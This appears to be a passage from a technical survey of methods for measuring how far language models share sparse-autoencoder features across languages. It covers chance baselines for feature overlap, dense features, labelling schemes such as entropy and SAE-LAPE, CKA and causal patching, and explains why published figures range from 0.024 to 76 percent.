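Karne found an average of 22.4 active features out of 16,384 at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, which gives $p = 0.0014$ and $J_0 = 0.0007$. Only about one pair of unrelated sentences in 33 would share a feature by chance. Karne's average overlap of 0.13 for unrelated English and Russian sentences corresponds to about five shared features in a typical pair.

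The uniform model fails because some features fire far more often than others. If feature $i$ fires on a fraction $p_i$ of texts, two texts are expected to share $\sum p_i^2$ features by chance, and squaring gives most of the weight to frequent features. Eight features that each fire on 80 percent of texts would supply 6.4 of the 22.4 active features and 5.1 shared features. These eight make up 0.05 percent of the dictionary but would alone produce an overlap of 0.13.

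Some of the remaining overlap comes from similarities between the texts. Features for the end of a sentence or an informational style will be active on many of Karne's sentences, because all of them are edited prose and the activations are read at the last token.

Even features with a topic contribute to chance overlap. At layer 16, the topic features that Karne tested on Serbian also fired on about 22 percent of unrelated sentences, compared with about 5 percent at layer 53. This is not surprising, because some of the descriptions are as broad as "travel" or "news and politics".

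### Dense features

Dense features are those that fire on a large part of all text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) sets the cut-off at 10 percent of tokens and examines such features mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Its counts imply roughly 100 dense features in the dictionary for the final layer, which together would account for at least ten active features on an average token.

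Dense features respond to different things at different depths. In the early layers, many track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, or whether it is a content word such as a noun or verb. At the final layer, about 20 percent promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another 40 percent have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, but some of these affect the confidence of its predictions.

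In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found dense features that seem to represent whatever a passage is about. One pair switched between casino facts and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Such a feature could be active on an English text and an unrelated Chinese one but represent different things in each, and the Jaccard formula would still count it as shared.

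Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the dictionary uses two features to represent one axis. If exactly one of the pair is active on any text, and the first is active with probability $q$, two unrelated texts activate the same one with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. This probability is at least one half, so every such pair adds substantially to the baseline.

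Better training seems unlikely to lower the baseline by removing opposing pairs. Gao and colleagues saw these pairs in GPT-2 small and conjectured that they were symptoms of optimization failure. Sun and colleagues found evidence against this when they deleted the directions used by the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Deleting the directions of an equal number of ordinary features had no such effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense features. However, Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

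Dense features raise the chance baseline for overlap between languages whether or not they have a clear meaning. This effect is strongest under Anthropic's "active anywhere" rule, because most dense features fire at least once in almost any paragraph.

The baseline should also vary with layer and language pair. The share of dense features is stable through the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and rises in the last two. Features for the next token's first letter presumably fire less on Chinese than on French, which would make the English–Chinese baseline lower than the English–French one in those layers. Lindsey and colleagues were therefore right to pair unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages instead of using a single baseline.

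### Correcting for the baseline

The simplest way to account for the baseline $J_0$ is to subtract it, which leaves the excess overlap $J - J_0$. Dividing the excess by $1 - J_0$ expresses it as a share of the largest possible excess. A third method is to report the ratio $J/J_0$. The table shows all three measures for invented overlaps in a smaller and a larger model.

| | Smaller model | Larger model, same baseline | Larger model, higher baseline |
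|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between translations, $J$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Overlap between unrelated texts, $J_0$ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| $J - J_0$ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| $(J - J_0)/(1 - J_0)$ | 0.059 | 0.176 | 0.067 |
| $J/J_0$ | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

The raw overlap is 1.5 times as high in the larger model. If both models have a baseline of 0.15, the excess over the baseline is 3 times as high in the larger model. If the larger model's baseline is 0.25 and the smaller model's is still 0.15, the excess is the same in both. In that case, dividing the excess by $1 - J_0$ gives the larger model a slightly higher score, while the ratio $J/J_0$ gives it a lower one.

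A simple model of the active sets favours the second method, with one change. Suppose a fraction $s_0$ of a text's features are generic and fire on every text, and a fraction $r$ of the rest also fire on the translation. The shared fraction is then $s = s_0 + r(1 - s_0)$, which gives

$$r = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

The formula recovers $r$ exactly from shared fractions, but not from Jaccard overlaps. Karne's overlaps of 0.39 and 0.13 convert to shared fractions of about 0.56 and 0.23, which give an $r$ of about 0.43. Putting the Jaccard values straight into the formula gives only 0.30. An $r$ of 0.43 means that about 43 percent of the features that aren't generic remain when the language, script and wording change. This estimate assumes that the generic features are the same for every pair of texts, which is only roughly true.

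Any claim that one model shares twice as much as another depends on these choices. If both models have the same baseline, subtracting it increases the ratio between their overlaps. A raw ratio of two stays at two or above after subtraction as long as the baseline of the model with the higher overlap is no more than twice the other's. With overlaps of 0.10 and 0.20, baselines of 0.03 and 0.06 leave 0.07 and 0.14, a ratio of 2, while baselines of 0.03 and 0.10 leave 0.07 and 0.10, a ratio of about 1.4.

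If Anthropic's "more than twice the proportion" refers to raw overlap, subtracting the baselines would weaken the claim only if Haiku's baseline were more than twice the smaller model's. Karne's results are some evidence against such a gap, since he found nearly identical baselines in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. However, he gave all three dictionaries the same width and a similarly low L0, which Anthropic may not have done.

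Researchers could also drop the dense features before computing overlap, but the result would then depend on the cut-off. Unrelated texts would still share features for topic and style, so a measured baseline would remain necessary.

### The paraphrase ceiling

The formulas above treat 1 as the highest possible overlap, but Karne's English sentences and their English paraphrases reached only 0.63. Since his comparison between English and Russian also involved rewording, 0.63 is a more realistic ceiling for it. Placing the overlap of 0.39 on a scale from the baseline of 0.13 to this ceiling gives

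$$\frac{0.39 - 0.13}{0.63 - 0.13} = 0.52.$$

By this measure, changing the language, script and wording leaves about half as much overlap as changing the wording alone. The same calculation with shared fractions gives 0.61, so the result still depends on the formula.

This scale cancels any change that shifts or stretches all three numbers equally. It would cancel the uniform drop that Karne saw with a wider dictionary if the baseline fell by the same amount, but a baseline of 0.13 can't fall much.

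The baseline and the ceiling are not fully comparable, because the baseline compares English with Russian and the ceiling compares English with English. Unrelated sentences in the same language probably overlap by more than 0.13. Karne himself used 1 as the reference for the wording comparison, not a baseline of unrelated sentences.

The ceiling is not a true maximum either. Features for Serbian sentences written in Cyrillic and Latin letters overlapped by 0.73, which would be 1.2 on this scale, because changing the script changes the features less than rewording does. The ceiling also depends on how heavily the paraphraser rewrites. A lighter rewrite would raise it and lower the scores of the same translations.

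This can distort comparisons between models of different sizes. Karne's earlier study found lower overlap between paraphrases in the largest Gemma model than in the smallest. Dividing by a lower ceiling would raise the larger model's score even if its raw overlap between languages were no higher. Researchers who rescale should report the baseline, the ceiling and the raw overlap for each model, so readers can see which one explains a difference in scores.

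### Averages over layers, language pairs and texts

Karne's 0.39 is an average over all the layers of Gemma-3-27B. Overlap drops in the first layer or two, climbs to 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and declines again toward the output. If the baseline and ceiling in those middle layers were close to their averages, the rescaled peak would be 0.88, compared with 0.52 for the all-layer average.

Averages over layers are hard to compare between models of different depth. Karne analysed 25 layers in the smallest Gemma and 47 in the middle one, and plotted the curves against relative depth. This lines up the first and last layers of the models, but the stages in between may not match. For example, if the first four and last four layers of every model handle words in a particular language and have an overlap of 0.15, and all other layers have 0.45, then a 25-layer model averages 0.35 and a 62-layer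 model 0.41. The middle layers of both models organize languages in the same way, but the deeper model has a higher average because language-specific layers make up a smaller share of it.

Choosing only the most promising layers also makes models harder to compare. For each model, Bogdanov and Huang picked the range of layers where whole activations were most alike across languages, which was layers 16 to 26 of Qwen3-1.7B and layers 21 to 34 of Qwen3-4B. The shared fraction averages 27 percent over the smaller model's range and 28 percent over the larger model's. The highest single value is 62 percent in the smaller model and 51 percent in the larger one. Leaving out the last layer of the smaller model's range would lower its average to 24 percent, so a ranking of these two models depends as much on the choice of layers as on the models.

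The choice of languages also affects the average. Anthropic's three languages form three pairs, and only English and French share an alphabet. Bogdanov and Huang's six languages form 15 pairs, six of which share the Latin alphabet. Adding German and Spanish to Anthropic's test would probably raise the average overlap without any change to Claude. Plotting each pair separately, as Lindsey and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

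Researchers also have to choose how to combine overlaps across texts. Suppose the two language versions of one text share 5 of the 10 features active on either version, and those of another text share 20 of 100. The average of the two overlaps is 0.35, but pooling the counts gives 25/110, or 0.23, because the second text has far more active features. Averaging gives every text equal weight, which is usually what a researcher wants, but it lets short texts with few active features add a lot of noise.

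A factor such as "twice" can also depend on whether one averages the ratios or the overlaps. Suppose a smaller model has overlaps of 0.04 and 0.20 at two depths and a larger model has 0.12 and 0.22. The ratios are 3 and 1.1, which average about 2. Averaging the overlaps first gives 0.12 and 0.17, a ratio of 1.4. Averaging the ratios gives great weight to depths where the smaller model's overlap is near zero, which is where the measurement is least reliable.

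### Confidence intervals

A study with 300 sentences, 62 layers and 22 active features per text produces hundreds of thousands of observations, but they are far from independent. The same feature fires on many sentences, and the features active on one sentence vary together. Neighbouring layers are also closely related, since each adds only a little to the residual stream. Bogdanov and Huang calculate intervals that treat layers as separate trials, but warn that layers within a model are correlated and treat the intervals as only descriptive.

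The usual remedy is a clustered bootstrap. The researcher draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much it varies. The clusters can be texts or features, and this choice can change the conclusion.

For example, native speakers had corrected 88 of Karne's 300 Serbian paraphrases, and he checked whether topic features missed those sentences more often. For the paraphrases in Cyrillic, the miss rate was 3.4 percentage points higher on corrected sentences. Resampling features gave a 95 percent interval of 1.2 to 5.6 points, but resampling sentences gave an interval of −0.7 to 7.8 points, which includes zero. The paraphrases in Latin letters showed the same pattern.

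Karne concluded that there was no robust difference, and the wider interval is the right one to use. Correction is a property of a sentence, so the number of corrected sentences limits the strength of the evidence, however many features fire on each. Resampling features treats the 300 sentences as fixed and tests only whether other features would behave the same way.

Resampling texts shows how much the overlap between languages might change with new paragraphs, and Karne's intervals for his overlap curves cover this variation. Resampling features shows whether a handful of features might be responsible for the result, which is a real risk for the baseline. At layer 31, his topic features failed to fire on unrelated English sentences 81 percent of the time, but the interval from resampling features ran from 66 to 96 percent, probably because a few features that fire very often have a large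 effect on the average. Neither kind of resampling covers the variation between dictionaries trained from different seeds.

A comparison of two models should use the same texts for both and recalculate the difference between the models in every resample, so that an unusually easy paragraph affects both. Ratios of excess overlap can be much less stable than differences. Suppose the smaller model's overlap is 0.20 ± 0.02 and the baseline is exactly 0.15, so its excess is between 0.03 and 0.07. If the larger model's excess is 0.15, the ratio of the two excesses is between about 2 and 5, while their difference is between 0.08 and 0.12. These ranges don't include any uncertainty in the larger model's overlap or the baseline.

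## Labelling each feature by the languages it fires on

Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice "the proportion of its features" is based on the paragraph experiment, which used a Jaccard overlap that covers only the features two particular texts activate. To measure sharing across the whole dictionary, researchers run a large multilingual sample through the model, record how often each feature fires in each language and label the feature accordingly. Published figures for the share of features that fire across languages range from about 0.02 percent to 76 percent.

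### The entropy score

Harrasse and colleagues score each feature of their cross-layer transcoders by how evenly it fires across English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They use 600,000 sequences of 16 tokens, or 120,000 per language, and count a feature as active on a sequence if it fires on at least one token. If $A_l(f)$ is the number of sequences in language $l$ on which feature $f$ is active, the score is

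$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}(f)}, \qquad H(f) = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l} p_l(f)\,\ln p_l(f).$$

Dividing by $\ln 5$ means that a feature spread evenly across the five languages scores 1. A feature with 90 percent of its active sequences in English and 2.5 percent in each of the other four scores about 0.29.

The sample has to be balanced across languages. If 80 percent of the sequences were English, a feature that fired at the same rate in every language would score only 0.48.

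Very different features can have the same score, so the score can't show how many languages share a feature. A feature that fires equally in English, French and German and never in Arabic or Chinese scores $\ln 3/\ln 5$, or 0.68. So does a feature with two thirds of its active sequences in English and a twelfth in each of the other four languages.

To summarize a layer, Harrasse and colleagues multiply each feature's score by its firing rate, measured on 4 million tokens, and average the results. The weighting can greatly change the result. Suppose a layer has one feature that fires on every English token and nowhere else, so it scores 0, and nine features that each fire on one token in a thousand and score 0.9. The plain average is 0.81. If the weighted average divides by the sum of the firing rates, it is 0.04, because nearly all the activity comes from the English feature.

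The weighted score is fairly low in the early layers, rises sharply in the middle and falls again toward the output. This happened in 12-layer models whose training text was 20 to 90 percent English, and in a model trained without any English the score peaked at layers 5 and 6. In the model trained on equal amounts of each language, a few features fire on 50 to 100 percent of the tokens in their language. Features this frequent could pull down the weighted average on their own, so the fall in the late layers doesn't mean that most features there belong to one language.

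The size of the early rise depends on the sample. The main figure uses only the 100 sequences that activate each feature most strongly, which gives consistently lower scores than the full sample. Sampling noise can explain little of this gap, since 100 random sequences would lower an evenly spread feature's score by only about 0.01. The gap is largest in the earliest layers, where many features respond mainly to a single token but also fire on unrelated ones. Harrasse and colleagues sensibly chose the top 100 sequences for this reason, but that choice also makes the early layers look more language-specific.

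Weak activations can distort the score in the last layer too. On the full sample, the curve for Llama 3.2 1B jumps at the final layer. Harrasse and colleagues suggest this comes from features with small activations, which matter little for reconstruction but strongly affect the score.

They also report that 77 to 84 percent of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English, which is hard to interpret. They call a feature specific to a language if it fires on at least 3 percent of tokens and at least half of the sequences it fires on are in that language. By this definition, two languages could share only features whose sequences are split exactly evenly between them, so the overlap should be close to zero. The percentages must come from some other rule.

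### The monolinguality score

Deng and colleagues use the strength of a feature's activation as well as its frequency. For feature $s$ and language $L$, they average the activation over all tokens in $L$ and subtract the mean of the corresponding averages for the other languages:

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L}\mu_s^I.$$

Here $\mu_s^L$ is the average activation in language $L$ and $K$ is the number of languages. The researchers used the first 100 texts in each of ten languages from FLORES-200, a collection of parallel sentences. A feature that averages 12 in French, 3 in Spanish and 0 in the other eight languages has a French score of about 11.7.

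Because the score is a difference, it favours features with high activations. A feature that averages 60 in French and 45 in every other language scores 15, which ranks it above the feature in the previous example even though it is strongly active in every language. In practice, the top features were mostly language-specific. Removing the top two for a language increased the model's prediction error on that language far more than on others.

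A feature that scores high for one language can also fire on others. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish. Removing the French features considerably increased the error on Spanish in some layers but barely changed the error on Japanese.

The features also respond to context. When Deng and colleagues put French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences, the Spanish features were more active on those nouns than when the nouns stood alone. Labels assigned from monolingual text therefore reflect the language of the passage as well as the language of the word.

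The method ranks features and has no cut-off for calling one "shared", so it doesn't yield a percentage.

### SAE-LAPE

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* gives a count. Its SAE-LAPE method starts from $p^k$, the fraction of tokens in language $k$ on which a feature fires. The researchers measured this in Llama 3.2 1B for 15 languages, using 40,000 to 120,000 tokens per language.

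The method first removes features that fire on fewer than 10 percent of tokens or 98 percent of examples in every language. It then assigns each remaining feature to every language where its firing rate is at least half its highest rate in any language. For example, a feature that fires on 40 percent of German tokens and 19 percent of English tokens belongs only to German. If it fired on 20 percent of English tokens, it would belong to both. The method also computes an entropy, but it sorts features by these cut-offs.

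This gave 540 language-specific features and 503 shared ones, out of about 2.1 million in the dictionaries for the model's 16 layers. Features shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers. At the strongest setting, suppressing the features common to all 15 languages raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by between 10 percent in English and 26 percent in Bulgarian.

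The filters keep the percentage of shared features small, regardless of how the model represents languages. Each token activates at most 32 features per layer, so the firing rates of all the features in a layer add up to at most 32 in each language, or 480 over 15 languages. A shared feature needs a rate above 0.10 in one language and above 0.05 in another, so it takes up at least 0.15 of this total. A layer can therefore have at most 480/0.15 = 3,200 shared features, which is 2.4 percent of its 131,072 features. For features shared by all 15 languages, the limit is about 0.5 percent.

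The measured share was 0.024 percent.

### The 76 percent figure for Tiny Aya

The highest figure comes from Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya*, a 2026 community post that has not been peer reviewed. Farseen Shaikh, an independent researcher, wrote it as part of the lab's open-science programme. Tiny Aya is a 3.35-billion-parameter model that Cohere Labs built for more than 70 languages.

Shaikh's team trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 28 of the model's 36 layers, using text balanced across 61 languages. They then ran about 1,000 FLORES-200 sentences in each of those languages through the model and sorted the features into four groups:

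| Label | Criterion | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Firing spread widely across writing systems (entropy of at least 0.70) | 12,504 |
| Script-specific | Firing concentrated in one writing system (cut-off of 0.50) | 975 |
| Language-specific | Firing concentrated in one language (cut-off of 0.60) | 226 |
| Mixed | None of these | 2,640 |

These counts are for the general version of the model. The universal share was similar in the three regional versions, at 76 to 79 percent.

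The label "universal" is weaker than it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that the sample has 12 writing systems and that the entropy runs from 0 to 1, as the cut-off suggests. A feature that fires equally in six of them and never in the others would score 0.72 and count as universal, even if it fires on only one language in each of the six. The post reports no results for other cut-offs.

The dictionary's looser thresholds in use also make broad firing more likely. The team trained it to keep an average of 64 features active per token, but about 140 are active in use. Shaikh warns that this puts some weakly active features in the universal group and that the exact figure depends on the threshold setting. He considers only the dominance of shared features reliable. That is a fair reading for this layer, but the post covers only one layer, one dictionary width and one random seed.

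In Shaikh's post, the average Irish token activated about 645 features, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. Many features therefore seemed specific to Irish only because Irish text activates so many features, and 752 of the 941 language-specific features were Irish. Shaikh corrected for this by giving each language an equal share of the total firing, which reduced the number of language-specific features to 226, of which 93 were Irish. Harrasse and colleagues balance the number of sequences in each language but not the number of activations, so their scores could have a milder version of this bias.

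### Why the answers differ so much

SAE-LAPE and the Tiny Aya study differ in nearly every choice that affects the percentage.

| | SAE-LAPE, Llama 3.2 1B | Tiny Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 15 | 61 |
| Layers | all 16 | one |
| Features in the dictionary | about 2.1 million | 16,384 |
| Active features per token and layer | 32 | about 140 |
| Average firing rate of a feature | 0.024% of tokens | 0.85% of tokens |
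| Features that can get a label | only very frequent ones | nearly all |
| Shared features | 503 | 12,504 |
| Share of the whole dictionary | 0.024% | 76% |
| Share of features labelled shared or specific | 48% | 91% |

The bottom row uses a different denominator. Nearly half of the 1,043 features that SAE-LAPE labelled are shared, so changing only the denominator raises the result about 2,000-fold. For Tiny Aya, leaving out the mixed group raises the result from 76 to 91 percent.

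The frequency filter explains most of the remaining gap. To pass the 10 percent cut-off, a feature has to fire about 400 times as often as the average feature in the Llama dictionary, but would need to fire only 12 times as often as the average in the Tiny Aya dictionary. Many of Tiny Aya's universal features would probably fail the Llama filters, although nobody has applied both methods to the same dictionary.

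Counting dead features can also lower the percentage. Only about 0.1 percent of Tiny Aya's features are dead, so the result is the same with or without them. If only about 35 percent were alive, as in the largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues cite, a universal share of 76 percent among the live features would be 27 percent of the whole dictionary.

The number of languages a feature must fire on can matter just as much. SAE-LAPE requires two languages out of 15, while *A Universal Vibe?* requires all three of its own. Nguyen and colleagues looked for translation features in four settings that varied the languages of the source, target and prompt. Twenty-two features appeared in all four settings in Gemma 3. Those 22 are 49 percent of the 45 features found for translation from English to Chinese with an English prompt, but only 11 percent of the 206 found for Chinese to Japanese with a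 Chinese prompt.

These choices could also create an apparent trend with model size. If a larger model gets a dictionary twice as wide, still with 32 features active per token, the average firing rate halves. The highest share that SAE-LAPE could report then falls from 2.4 to 1.2 percent, so the larger model could appear to share less across languages. With entropy labels, the larger model could instead appear to share more if its dictionary has a higher L0, because the additional weak activations may spread across languages. Comparing models would require the same criterion for each, live features as the denominator, and several cut-offs.

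### Firing in many languages for unrelated reasons

Even a perfectly measured firing profile doesn't show what a feature responds to. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines SAEs for GPT-2 and finds that 18 to 32 percent of the active features in each layer don't distinguish between different senses of the same word. One feature fires with similar strength on 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell". Using a dictionary four times as wide makes almost no difference.

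That study covers English words, but the same problem could easily arise between languages. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German. A feature that responds to the string would fire in both languages and count as shared, even though the meanings differ.

The SAE-LAPE study found features that respond to different things in different languages. One feature labelled as Japanese is also strongly active on certain Bulgarian morphemes, the small units that make up words, and another labelled as Turkish responds to verb endings in Romance languages. The labels depend on how often a feature fires, so they miss cases where a feature fires rarely but strongly in a second language.

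Parallel text can rule out many coincidences if a feature counts only when it fires on both versions of a sentence, as in Karne's comparisons. Deng et al. and Shaikh also used translated sentences, but computed their scores from totals for each language. They could have used the same model runs to check whether a feature fired on the same sentences in different languages.

Names and technical terms that stay the same in translation would remain a problem, as Shaikh acknowledges of the FLORES sentences.

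Labels based on whether a feature fires also hide how strongly it fires. Harrasse and colleagues trace some of their models' failures outside English to features that are only weakly active. On the prompt "the opposite of 'men' is", the features for the pair "men and women" responded more strongly in English than in other languages. Strengthening these features while weakening those that copied "men" from the prompt produced the right answer in the languages where the model had failed. Such a feature can fire equally often in every language, and so score 1, but be too weak in Arabic to affect the answer.

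A more practical test is whether a classifier trained on the features in one language works in another. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the SAE features of Gemma 2 9B. Classifiers trained on English also worked in Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian, but moderately less well than classifiers trained on each of those languages. This suggests that many of the useful features carry over. Some of the drop in performance may instead come from people being abusive about different things in different languages.

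## Similarity of whole activations and tests of interchangeability

Every percentage of shared features depends on the sparse dictionary used to measure it, including the dictionary's width, thresholds, L0 and random seed. Researchers can avoid this dependence by directly comparing the activation vectors of a text and its translation. This gives one score per layer, but it can't show which features the two languages share or what share of the total they are. To find out whether activity from one language can stand in for activity from another, researchers have to swap the two and see what the model does.

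### Cosine similarity of translated sentences

The simplest comparison takes the average activation vector of a sentence, $x$, and of its translation, $y$, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two activation vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In two open models, LLaMA2 and BLOOM, *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) reports cosines between English and other languages that peak at around 0.8 in the middle layers and fall in the final ones. This pattern holds even for English and Arabic.

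A cosine of 0.8 is weaker evidence of similarity than it may seem, because the vectors of unrelated sentences often point in similar directions too, a property known as anisotropy. For example, if vectors had only two coordinates and two unrelated sentences gave (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine would be 0.98, even though they have opposite signs on the only coordinate that distinguishes them. Subtracting the average vector, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

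Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, found anisotropy in four models with 1.4 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on English and Finnish. The cosine between translated sentences rose quickly between layers 4 and 6, stayed high, and dropped sharply after layer 22 of 24. The cosine between random English and Finnish sentences followed the same curve. Translations scored higher than random pairs, but there was a clear gap even in an untrained model. Leino and Tiedemann suggest that names written the same way in both languages may contribute to this gap.

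*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) subtracts the score for unrelated sentences, which corrects for anisotropy but not for the gap in the untrained model. Leino and Tiedemann also measured correlations between the two languages' activations after a linear transformation. Their score peaked at about 0.7 on 20,000 translated pairs, well above the scores for shuffled pairs and for the untrained model. This is much better evidence that the trained models share something across languages.

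### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of sentences instead of individual pairs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks, though the formula comes from earlier work on kernel methods. Let each row of $X$ be the activation vector of one English sentence, and let the same row of $Y$ be the vector of its translation. After subtracting the average of every column, linear CKA is

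$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is equal to a comparison of two tables, one with the dot products between all pairs of English sentences and one with those between all pairs of translations. CKA is therefore high if sentences that are similar to each other in English are also similar to each other in the other language.

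Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA so that rotating all the vectors in one set, or multiplying them by a constant, leaves the score unchanged. Suppose four English sentences have the centred vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their French translations have (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Each French vector is the English one rotated by 90 degrees, so the cosine within each pair is 0, but the CKA is 1.

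Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared small models that were each trained on a single language, with separate vocabularies and weights. Across 36 language pairs, translated sentences had an average CKA of 0.78 at the last layer, compared with 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences in one language. Related languages scored higher than unrelated ones, with 0.82 for English and German compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

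These models can't share features in the sense used for overlap, because each has its own set of directions. Zhou and colleagues also used each sentence's vector from one model to search for its translation among the vectors from another. They found the right one 0.2 percent of the time, although the CKA was 0.71. After they fitted a single rotation to a separate set of translated sentences, the success rate rose to 88.7 percent and the CKA stayed the same. A high CKA therefore shows that content is arranged similarly in two languages, but the features could be entirely different.

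### What CKA avoids and what it adds

CKA needs no dictionary, so feature splitting, activation thresholds and the language mix of the dictionary's training text can't affect it. It has other weaknesses, some of which could also make sharing appear to rise with model size.

**A few high-variance directions can dominate CKA.** *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA depends on the square of the variance along a direction. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and is identical in two languages, while 50 others have a variance of 1 each and are unrelated. A third of the variance is then unrelated, but the CKA is 10,000/10,050, or 0.995. Dense features could have this effect if they are strong and vary from text to text. In tests on image classifiers, *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) found that CKA was much less sensitive than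 the paper's own measure to the removal of important directions.

**Outliers can lower the score.** Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving part of a set of vectors far enough in one direction can greatly reduce the CKA between the original and changed sets, even if only one vector moves. In an image classifier, they moved all the vectors of one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. The CKA fell to almost 0, although the same linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90 percent accuracy. A few oddly tokenized translations could probably lower the CKA between two languages in a similar way.

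**Small samples raise the score.** Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the CKA between unrelated sets grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. For random, normally distributed activations it is roughly

$$\mathrm{CKA}_0 \approx \frac{D}{n + D}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

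where $n$ is the number of sentences and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. $D$ is the effective dimension, which equals the vector's full length only if the variance is spread evenly. With an effective dimension of 50, the chance score would be about 0.05 for 1,000 sentences and 0.45 for 60.

Wider models can therefore look more similar across languages by chance. Effective dimension seems to matter more than width, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues. Its preregistered test reduced every model's activations to 128 principal components, which barely changed how CKA above chance rose along the BLOOMZ family.

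Gröger and colleagues also point out that reporting only the best layer favors deeper models, which have more layers that could score high by chance. They correct for this by shuffling the pairs many times and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, for each shuffle. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives a formula that corrects for small samples but not for choosing the best layer.

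Zhou and colleagues' results show why the chance level has to be measured for each setting. When they compared aligned words instead of whole sentences, the CKA fell from 0.78 to 0.38 and the shuffled score from 0.17 to 0.03. The formula predicts a lower chance level for words, since there are far more words than sentences. In the middle layer, the CKA for English and Amharic was 0.81, almost the same as for English and Tagalog, but the shuffled score was 0.41 for English and Amharic and 0.25 for English and Tagalog.

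Researchers also use CKA to choose layers for other experiments. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) computes it on school chemistry questions in several languages to help decide which layers of a model to remove knowledge from.

### Five models solving the same problems

Bogdanov and Huang combined CKA, feature overlap and a test of function in one study. They tested five open models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on the models' own solutions to school maths problems in six languages.

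The researchers computed CKA at the last token of the reasoning, just before the answer, to choose which layers to study. In four of the models, CKA peaked in the last 12 percent of the layers, much later than the middle layers where translated paragraphs overlap most. This is probably because the model has already worked out the answer by then, and the answer is the same number in every language. In Phi-3-mini, CKA peaked at layer 9, about a third of the way through. The researchers used only the 60 to 202 problems that each model solved in every language, so the CKA expected by chance could be high and the choice of layers is uncertain.

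The TopK SAE at each chosen layer has four times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions, and 128 of them are active per token. The shared fraction was 87 to 96 percent in Gemma-3-4B, 4 to 6 percent in Llama-3.2-3B, and 1 to 17 percent in Phi-3-mini. In the two Qwen3 models, it rose with depth from 11–15 percent to 50–62 percent.

Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale, since models of similar size gave such different results. The models also differ in their training data, and the dictionary for Qwen3-4B was trained on 5.4 million activation vectors, compared with 0.8 million for Llama.

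### Causal patching

To test whether the shared features also have the same function in each language, Bogdanov and Huang used causal patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state and measures how the output changes. To patch English values into a French solution, for example, they took these steps:

1. Run the model on its own French solution and record the residual stream at one layer and token. Do the same for its English solution to the same problem, at the same distance from the end.
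2. Pass both vectors through the SAE's encoder and find the set $S$ of features that are active in both.
3. Replace the French strengths of the features in $S$ with the English ones, and leave all other features alone.
4. Rebuild the French vector from the altered features, and add back the part of it that the SAE had failed to reconstruct.
5. Put the new vector into the French run, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the model's probabilities for the next token after the reasoning with the original ones.

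Because the decoder is linear, steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{French}} + \sum_{j \in S} \left(f_j^{\text{English}} - f_j^{\text{French}}\right) d_j,$$

where $r$ is the residual-stream vector, $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is its direction. Only differences in strength have any effect. If a feature has strength 5 in French and 4 in English, the patch subtracts its direction once. The output can therefore stay the same because the strengths were similar, or because the model makes little use of the feature at that point.

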